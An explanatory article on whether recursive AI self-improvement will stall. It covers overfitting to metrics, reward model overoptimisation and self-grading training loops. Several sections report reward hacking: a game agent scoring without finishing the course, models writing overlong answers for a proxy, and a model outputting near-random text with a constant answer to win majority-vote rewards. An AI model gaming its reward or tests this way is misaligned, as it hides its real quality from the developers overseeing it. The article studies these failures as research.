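# Why Recursive Self-Improvement in AI Might Stall: Narrow Objectives, Diminishing Returns and the Need for a New Paradigm

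## Recursive self-improvement and the argument that it will stall

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to improve the process that produces AI systems, so that each generation helps build the next. It began as a thought experiment in the 1960s. By 2026 it was routine at AI companies, where language models write much of the code behind their successors and run many of the experiments. Some researchers expect each improvement to speed up the next until progress becomes explosive. Others expect progress to stall. They argue that the loop optimizes for whatever scores can be measured, that each further gain takes more resources, and that the loop cannot discover the new kind of AI that would make gains easier again.

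### How developers build a model, and how much of the work AI does

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, developers run vast amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the next fragment of text better. The *loss* is the size of its prediction errors. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Scoring is easiest when a program can do it, such as checking a sum or running tests on code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this automatic scoring with a number of recent gains in coding and mathematics. Developers evaluate the resulting model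 on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

The final training run takes a small part of the computing power used for research. Before committing to it, researchers test ideas in experiments, often on small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final runs.

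AI now does a large but uneven share of the work of building AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide this work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what to test and what the results mean). By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and it could match or beat skilled people at running experiments that someone else had specified. It was still well behind them at choosing goals: which problem matters, which result to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

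### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for explosive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

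A machine that can design a better machine may still design one that is only slightly better. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified an assumption that Good's argument needs, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is false, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Thorstad (2022) takes this route in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

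Part of the disagreement arises because people define "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differently. In a 2026 note for METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some writers apply "RSI" to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and still others, including Favaro and Clark, require full autonomy. In their joint paper, Cunningham and colleagues replace "RSI" with four terms.

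A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies have one (engineers design computer chips on computers), so a loop doesn't show that AI is doing the research. *R&D automatability*, or automated research, is the point at which AI can, on its own and for the same cost, improve technology at least as much as human researchers can. People might still do research after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress also wouldn't necessarily speed up, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the automated researchers' ability to find them.

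*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. It could begin before full automation if AI helped human researchers enough. An *intelligence explosion* is the extreme case, in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. Acceleration does not guarantee one. If capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the doublings instead take twelve months, six, four, three and so on (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), progress still speeds up forever, but capability remains finite at every date. Acceleration may also stop, because the strength of the feedback can change as the technology advances.

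### What counts as a stall

A stall means that the self-improvement loop keeps running but its gains slow, stop, reverse or stay within a few tasks. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another.

Whether shrinking gains end in a plateau depends on how fast they shrink. In Chalmers's halving sequence, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on compound to a total that never exceeds about 21 per cent. If each gain is instead 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total has no ceiling, though doubling the starting level takes more than 600 generations. Engineering limits also impose some ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if software already uses a chip at half its possible efficiency, better software can at most double that efficiency.

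In a collapse, the system gets worse. Salvaggio compares a closed loop that gets no new input to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where each pass adds distortion.

Acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems, from *broad* ones, which matter across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research for the loop to speed up. AI could therefore improve ever faster at software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, with little change in messier work. The economists think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though they allow that narrow gains may spill over. They also list several reasons why an acceleration might stall, but in the METR note Cunningham and Whitfill say that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them.

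Detecting a stall requires a measure that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark, because models soon approach the top score on any one test. The most common such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It fits a statistical model that places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale, using cases where several AI models have taken the same tests to estimate which tests are harder. An AI model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks.

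The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores and changes in the slope over time are meaningful. A general plateau would flatten the upward trend in the best score. According to Epoch AI, that score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year.

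The index is much less useful for spotting narrow acceleration because it consists of benchmarks, which Epoch AI warns developers can optimise for. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

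The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), accepts that the self-improvement loop is real but argues that it will not take off. Lambert says takeoff would require three things. The loop must close, so that models can keep producing better models. Each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last. And the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three.

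One argument that recursive self-improvement will stall is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Autoresearch, a tool from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) work directly on the chips to reduce a single number, such as the loss on a test set. Lambert expects this to succeed but to matter less than it seems, because people don't reliably find a model with a lower loss more useful. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which Lambert regards as a very different skill from raising one score.

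Lambert cites AutoML, a field that promised to automate the search for network designs and settings, as a precedent. It attracted immense hype during Lambert's doctoral years, 2017 to 2022, but never changed how Lambert worked. The parallel is loose because AutoML mostly searched among options people had specified in advance, whereas a coding agent writes new programs. Lambert grants that language models will go further than AutoML did.

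Running more agents at once also brings diminishing returns, because copies of similar models draw on the same stock of ideas, so the thousandth adds little to the first hundred. Lambert gives the example of a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents. Only some people could use thirty or forty well, and the next step would require thinking of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits the speed of the whole. Here that part is the intuition of a few top researchers and the time their experiments take. Favaro and Clark report that agents can already hand work to other agents, which would remove the need for a human organiser, but Lambert argues that AI managers will soon run into the same problem.

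Money and office politics are the remaining sources of friction, though Lambert considers them minor. People decide who gets computing power. The optimisations that agents now perform cost less than $1 million a day, and Lambert doubts that any company would let AI models run experiments from start to finish on equipment worth billions of dollars.

Lambert expected progress to continue, with a huge step in 2026, perhaps even systems that could replace most remote workers, and a trend that in hindsight looks "more linear than exponential". Whether the trend looks linear depends a good deal on the measure plotted. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year makes the time horizon almost seven times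 longer every year. Friction alone doesn't rule out acceleration either, because a loop that wastes a third of every gain still accelerates if what is left keeps growing. The essay relies on experience of building models and on analogy, and Lambert measures none of the losses.

Lambert's most far-reaching worry is that AI will make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing", meaning much better at making one small improvement after another to its current methods, without bringing the changes of approach that new categories of AI would need.

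### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for a stall needs four claims:

1. Loops keep the changes that raise a measurable target, and strong selection overfits it: the score goes up in ways that do not carry over to what it was meant to measure.
2. Within one method, each further gain costs more than the last.
3. Only a new *paradigm*, a basic way of building AI that fixes what can be improved and how fast returns fall, would restore the returns.
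4. A loop that optimises measurable targets will not find one.

If overfitting is the only problem, scores overstate progress, but some of each gain may be real, and developers can respond with broader tests. If the only problem is that each improvement is harder to find than the last, the outcome depends on whether the AI searching for improvements gets better faster than the search gets harder. If a new paradigm is also the only remedy, progress comes in waves, and a loop that can find the next paradigm only pauses between them. A lasting stall requires the fourth claim, which does not follow from the first. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a system that pursues only benchmark scores might find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress. Even if all four claims are true, human researchers could find the new paradigm themselves, with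 AI running their experiments.

Favaro and Clark write that self-improvement could stall because more computing power and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The way past that limit might be to replace the Transformer, the network design behind all current leading models. They consider this scenario unlikely, because no capability they can measure has yet levelled off. They also dispute how much AI's weakness at choosing research directions matters, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude does that kind of work well.

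A weak loop can also coexist with fast progress. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds outside inputs fixed, but in practice those inputs have grown enormously. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. They report estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves, has roughly tripled each year. Multiplying this by the lower figure for compute gives twelvefold annual growth in *effective compute*, or about 3.6 doublings a year. If algorithmic progress stopped while compute kept quadrupling, effective compute would still double twice a year, more than half the old pace. More capable models also earn more revenue, which buys more chips and data. This growth in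 inputs is limited by electricity, capital and, eventually, the size of the economy that pays for it.

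## What it means to overfit to a narrow objective

The first premise of the case for a stall is that a self-improvement loop overfits its *target metric*, the score it uses to decide which changes to keep. The score then rises faster than the quality it is meant to measure, such as how useful a model is to people. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law, and its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

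### Overfitting, reward hacking and specialisation

Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this can go wrong. If the longer answer is always the better one in the examples, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The language model then overfits to this objective by writing very long answers even where people would prefer a short one, as happened in the paper's experiments. Exposing the problem requires judging the answers in another way, because the reward model favours long answers to new questions too.

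In ordinary overfitting to data, the metric is sound but the sample is too small or has been reused too often. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents access to the data used to check their models and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the models scored more than 10 per cent better on that data than on data the agents had never seen. Fresh examples, scored in the same way, are enough to reveal this kind of overfitting.

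Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an AI system that learned to score highly in a racing video game without completing the course. Reward hacking is not clearly separate from overfitting to an objective, and Gao and colleagues treat the overuse of a reward model as a special case of it. Still, a model that overfits by writing overlong answers is doing its task, unlike the racing system, which abandoned the race.

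Specialisation can produce a real gain on a narrow task. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran a loop that improved a program for telling one type of forest cover from six others. The program's accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points on 50,000 examples that the loop had never used. That improvement is real even if it is useless on other tasks. A gain that fails to transfer to another task is evidence of overfitting only if the metric was supposed to stand for that task.

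### How selection inflates a score

A self-improvement loop generates candidate changes, scores each one, keeps the highest scorer and builds the next candidates from it. Each score is the candidate's true value plus some measurement error. Choosing the highest score favours good candidates, but also those whose errors happened to raise their scores. The winner's score therefore overstates its true value on average, even if the measurement is unbiased across all the candidates.

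Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Gao and colleagues prove the formula that applies here:

expected true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 1, so on average half of a candidate's score is real. The best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 on average, of which about 1.1 is real. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, of which about 2.7 is real. The overstatement grows from 1.1 to 2.7, but the larger search still finds a better candidate on average.

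Testing a thousand times as many candidates brought only two and a half times the real gain, though. Better measurement can achieve the same gain with fewer candidates. Halving the standard deviation of the error raises the real value of the best of 10,000 to about 3.4. With the original error, the loop would need to test a million candidates to do as well.

### Errors that stop the real gain

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds between a hundred and a million points to its score. The top scorer among 10 candidates will rarely have triggered the bug. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten will trigger it, and the one that gets the most extra points will win. Its score will be very high, but its true value will on average be no better than that of a candidate picked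 at random.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which a score is the sum of a true value and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are much less so, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it therefore falls back to the average for unselected candidates, which the researchers call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are light-tailed enough and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. For example, when true value and error are both normally distributed, both are usually fairly large in a candidate with a high score.

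Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous average reward by producing an extreme output very rarely, and the penalty stays small because its overall behaviour barely changes.

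Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, using 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about these kinds of reward models, although the team could observe only the rewards, not the errors in them. The optimistic result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they probably are not. A coding environment in which one exploit can outscore every legitimate solution looks closer to the heavy-tailed case.

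### The overoptimisation curves

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *reward overoptimisation* as a proxy score continuing to improve while actual quality stalls and eventually gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold model. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

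They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. In best-of-*n* sampling, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak at about 150 candidates and the gain would disappear at about 24 million. In reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results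 for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that drift away from those the proxy learned from, as in the example of length. Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain it, because real value would then keep rising with the score. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. A KL penalty merely acted like stopping optimisation earlier. The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

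The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). What remained unclear was how much optimisation a given quantity of human judgement can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a model much like the worked example above, in which the system picks among normally distributed options on the basis of pairwise comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

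√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches about ln M, the comparisons cannot support any more real gain, and further optimisation risks chasing the proxy's errors.

They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain when the comparisons contained no noise. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

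A better judge should help, but the usual way of identifying one can mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used each judge to train a story-writing model. Their gold model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the story-writing models on an Elo scale, which turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into ratings. One model's rating rose to 803 but had fallen to 501 by the end of the recorded training.

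Choosing a judge by its test accuracy can overfit to a narrow objective. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the writer with the higher peak rating. One judge also trained a better writer when it was 79.2 per cent accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 per cent.

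The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated writer began with the same line. Another language model preferred the stories from writers trained with the quick judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in ratings. Judge size had a clearer effect, with larger judges generally producing higher-rated writers even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

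### Bounded scores and fixed test suites

If a score has a maximum, gains in it must eventually shrink, even if the score is perfectly accurate. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, call this one half of a "stationarity dichotomy". If a system's score starts at V₀ and can never exceed B, its future gains cannot total more than B − V₀. A system that starts at 60 per cent can gain a full percentage point in at most 40 rounds, and a tenth of a point in at most 400. The other half is that a score that rises by at least some fixed amount every round eventually passes any ceiling.

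They argue that a system can escape the ceiling only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. This could happen without retraining the model. For example, an agent might write a debugging tool, keep it, and then make repairs that it previously could not check. They assume that the underlying model still ultimately limits what such tools can achieve.

A percentage score must flatten as it approaches 100, but capability can keep improving. Going from 90 to 99 per cent correct and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent both cut errors tenfold, but the first adds 9 points and the second only 0.9. Steady progress in reliability therefore looks like a stall on a percentage scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it has no maximum.

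Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observed shrinking gains in practice. They gave coding agents an initial attempt and three rounds of revision on each of 55 real software problems. For the stronger of two Claude models, the average gain per revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, problems already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds, and the remaining problems were harder. In separate data from a software company, the amount of code changed also fell over the course of a work session. It fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, so the decline need not come from a fixed set of reachable changes.

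They also conclude that a loop optimising against a fixed test suite will eventually overfit, based on a theorem that puts an upper limit on the gap between performance on N tests and performance on the wider population of tasks. The limit falls as N grows and rises as the system becomes able to write more varied programs. But an upper limit doesn't show that the gap will be large, and they concede that the quantity needed to calculate the limit is typically unknown for language models.

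The experiment by Sun and colleagues gives a sense of how large this overfitting can be. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the forest-cover program, and the loop kept whichever gained most on the same 2,000 test examples. Picking the best of eight favours lucky candidates, and over 200 rounds some useless changes will pass by chance. Reusing the examples adds to the problem, because each new proposal builds on results from the same examples used to evaluate it. Across 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no real improvement or did harm. Even so, the final programs were on average 7.04 percentage points better than the original, and scores on the test examples overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

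Nearly one decision in five was wrong, yet most of the progress was real, and Bertran and colleagues offer an explanation. On eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, they let an agent search for a good model and then gave a fresh agent a short description of the winning recipe. Descriptions of 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) were enough to reproduce most of the performance. A description that short has little room for accidental details of the test data. When the first agents had deliberately exploited the test data, their advantage disappeared once the fresh agents had only a short description to work from.

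Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts, learns only whether each one beats its previous best, and improves seven times. Those improvements could fall in about 14 million patterns. With so few patterns and 5,000 test examples, the same reasoning guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

All of this concerns ordinary overfitting to data. A loop that rewards long answers would pass every one of these checks, because fresh examples scored the same way share the same bias. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mismatch between an automatic check and real improvement can be unavoidable. It models a self-improving system as a program that adopts an update whenever the check approves it. If updates can depend on the check, no check that always finishes can approve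 every real improvement and nothing else, because someone can construct an update that works only if the check rejects it.

Limiting the running time and the number of proposals restores the guarantee, but only for the score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this limited score rises at every step while the true score falls at every step. This proves that such a chain is possible but doesn't show how often real systems would follow one. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget.

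### Tests that grow harder

As a remedy, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose continually expanding the test suite, for example by having the AI generate increasingly complex tests. New tests restore the room for improvement and stop the loop from tuning itself to old questions. They also make progress harder to track, because a score of 60 per cent on this year's test cannot be compared with 80 per cent on last year's unless some systems take both. Harder tests are also not necessarily broader, since a more difficult programming puzzle still doesn't show whether the resulting software is useful to people.

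When the test is a reward model, renewing it means collecting new judgements of the current model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement-learning curve that splitting the same amount of optimisation, *d*, into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final quality by βd ln k. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from eight to sixteen. The calculation assumes that the curve's coefficients, α and β, stay constant. Renewal also does not reduce the part of the overstatement that comes from measurement noise.

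Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated human judge. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round. Training each reward model on all the judgements collected so far worked best, but the computation needed for each new reward model grew in proportion to the number of rounds. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

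A developer can instead keep the same tests and require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Sun and colleagues propose a method in which the system that suggests changes is told only which change, if any, the loop has accepted. The method requires more evidence as the number of possible histories of earlier decisions grows. In their experiment, it accepted no false improvements and ended with a gain of 7.02 points, practically the same as taking the best scorer.

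The drawback is that small improvements can go undetected. Suppose the old and new versions give different results on a tenth of the tasks, and the developer tolerates a 5 per cent risk of any false acceptance in the whole run. With 2,000 test examples and eight candidates per round, their formula puts the smallest reliably detectable improvement at about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and about 6.3 points by round 200, after three accepted changes. A mature system that improves by a fraction of a point at a time would need a far larger test set.

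Harder tests also need correct answers, or some other reliable way of marking them. If people supply these, the loop can go no faster than those people can work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that a system that writes and marks its own tests can game them instead of improving.

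## Models trained on their own answers and their own grading

In the tightest self-improvement loop, a language model answers questions, grades its own answers and trains on the ones that pass, with no outside judge. In some versions it also writes the questions. Developers like these loops because human teaching is expensive and may run out. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that once a model matches its human supervisors, their feedback may no longer show it how to improve.

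### One cycle of the loop

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a cycle into three steps. The model first writes many answers to each question. It then acts as the *verifier* and grades them, for example with a mark out of ten. Finally, developers discard the answers with low marks and train the model on the rest.

Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly. When it checks its own answers, it approves 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57 per cent of the approved answers are right. If the model learned to imitate the approved answers perfectly, its accuracy would rise from 40 to 57 per cent. Song and colleagues call this difference, here 17 points, the *generation–verification gap*. If the model approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would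 be zero and the model would not improve.

For such a loop to work, the verifier only has to approve right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. This is a little weaker than the condition people often give, that judging must be more reliable than answering. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly could still gain from the verifier in the example. The verifier would judge only 78 per cent of that model's answers correctly, but 95 per cent of the answers it approved would be right.

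If the verifier stayed equally good, each cycle would double the odds of a right answer, from 2:3 to 4:3 to 8:3, and accuracy would rise from 40 to 57 to 73 per cent and on towards 100. In practice, the gains stop much sooner. When Song and colleagues ran such a loop on school maths problems, with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The large models stopped improving about as quickly as the small ones.

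A likely reason is that training removes the errors the verifier can detect and leaves the ones it accepts. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues found that the same verifier produced smaller gains when grading stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to detect. The loop also reduced the variety of answers. After several rounds, the model solved more questions than before when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. Some rare correct answers had disappeared, perhaps because the verifier could not recognise them.

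### Where models judge better than they answer

The size of the gap depends on both the task and the model. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, so Sudoku should suit self-improvement. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 small puzzles. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 per cent of them, and keeping only the answers it approved raised accuracy by 17 points. A 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing, because it couldn't reliably check completed grids.

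The gap was almost zero on trivia questions. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41 per cent correctly, and grading its own answers added less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, and that checking adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With more training, most of them became as good at producing answers as at recognising them. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce an answer faster than the ability to recognise it.

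The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues showed the models a correct answer and asked whether it was right, whereas a self-grading model can approve only answers it has produced. If none of its attempts is right, being able to recognise the right answer doesn't help. Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness in models as judges: after training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

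### Training on majority votes

The simplest way for a model to grade itself is to answer a problem many times and treat the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter maths model attempt each problem 32 times. Attempts that reached the most common answer received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, regardless of the true answer. This can work because correct attempts all agree, while mistakes tend to be spread over many answers.

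The researchers trained the model on 17,398 competition problems and tested it on others. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast as it did in training with the true answers, roughly doubling before it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps. Then accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers always agree, so this earned the full reward. Training with the true answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

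This strongly supports the first premise of the case for a stall. The target metric, agreement, rose while the accuracy it was meant to measure fell.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why voting reinforces mistakes as readily as correct answers. Suppose that a share p of the attempts at a problem gives the most common answer. Training against that vote until it has its full effect raises the share to

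p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far developers let the model move from its earlier behaviour. With k = 2, the share goes from 40 to 57 to 73 per cent, as in the earlier example. There, these figures were the probability of a right answer. Here they are the probability of the majority answer, whether it is right or wrong. Actual training moves only part of the way each time, but the share still approaches 100 per cent if the same answer keeps its majority.

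That process alone would produce a plateau. If the majority were right on 60 per cent of problems, accuracy would rise to 60 per cent and stay there. Accuracy collapses only if the model finds a shortcut that increases agreement on many problems at once, such as always giving the same answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer to match the consensus.

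Other ways of rewarding a model for its own confidence have the same weakness. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues tried voting and four measures of confidence. Accuracy rose early and later declined, and even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

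Some models stay stable longer than others. Of the combinations of model and subject tested in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a maths-specialised model training on maths remained stable under prolonged training with majority voting.

Developers can delay or avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking the model against the true answers on 1 per cent of the problems. Training was also more stable when they used the original model's votes throughout. Training only on the easiest third of the problems helped too, and they could identify these without true answers by choosing the problems on which the votes agreed most.

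Training a model on its own answers can also work well with a small number of true answers. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model received true answers for an easy 10 per cent of the data and labelled further problems itself. Its average score on five sets of maths problems was higher than that of a model trained with all the true answers. The self-made labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as the problems became harder.

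### Why wrong votes can still teach

If voting only strengthens a model's existing preferences, it should not correct the model when most of its answers to a problem are wrong, and on the problems used for training it rarely does. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, and in only three did its preferred answer change from right to wrong or wrong to right.

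Training can still improve a model's answers to other problems. He and colleagues also trained on six problems for which the most highly rewarded answers were mostly wrong, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adjusts the model using many problems at once. In a normal-sized batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to that problem. The effect of a wrong vote therefore depends mostly on whether the other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

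If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of problems. Correct votes share a direction, so their effect grows in proportion to that number. Multiplying the batch size by 100 then makes the errors ten times smaller relative to the useful signal. If the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch does not help.

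Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels and measuring how closely the resulting adjustment agreed with the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, agreement stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share according to the length of the answer, it fell to 0.29, and at 31 per cent it was slightly negative. Labels from actual majority votes gave results similar to random flipping, with agreement of about 1 in all five models tested.

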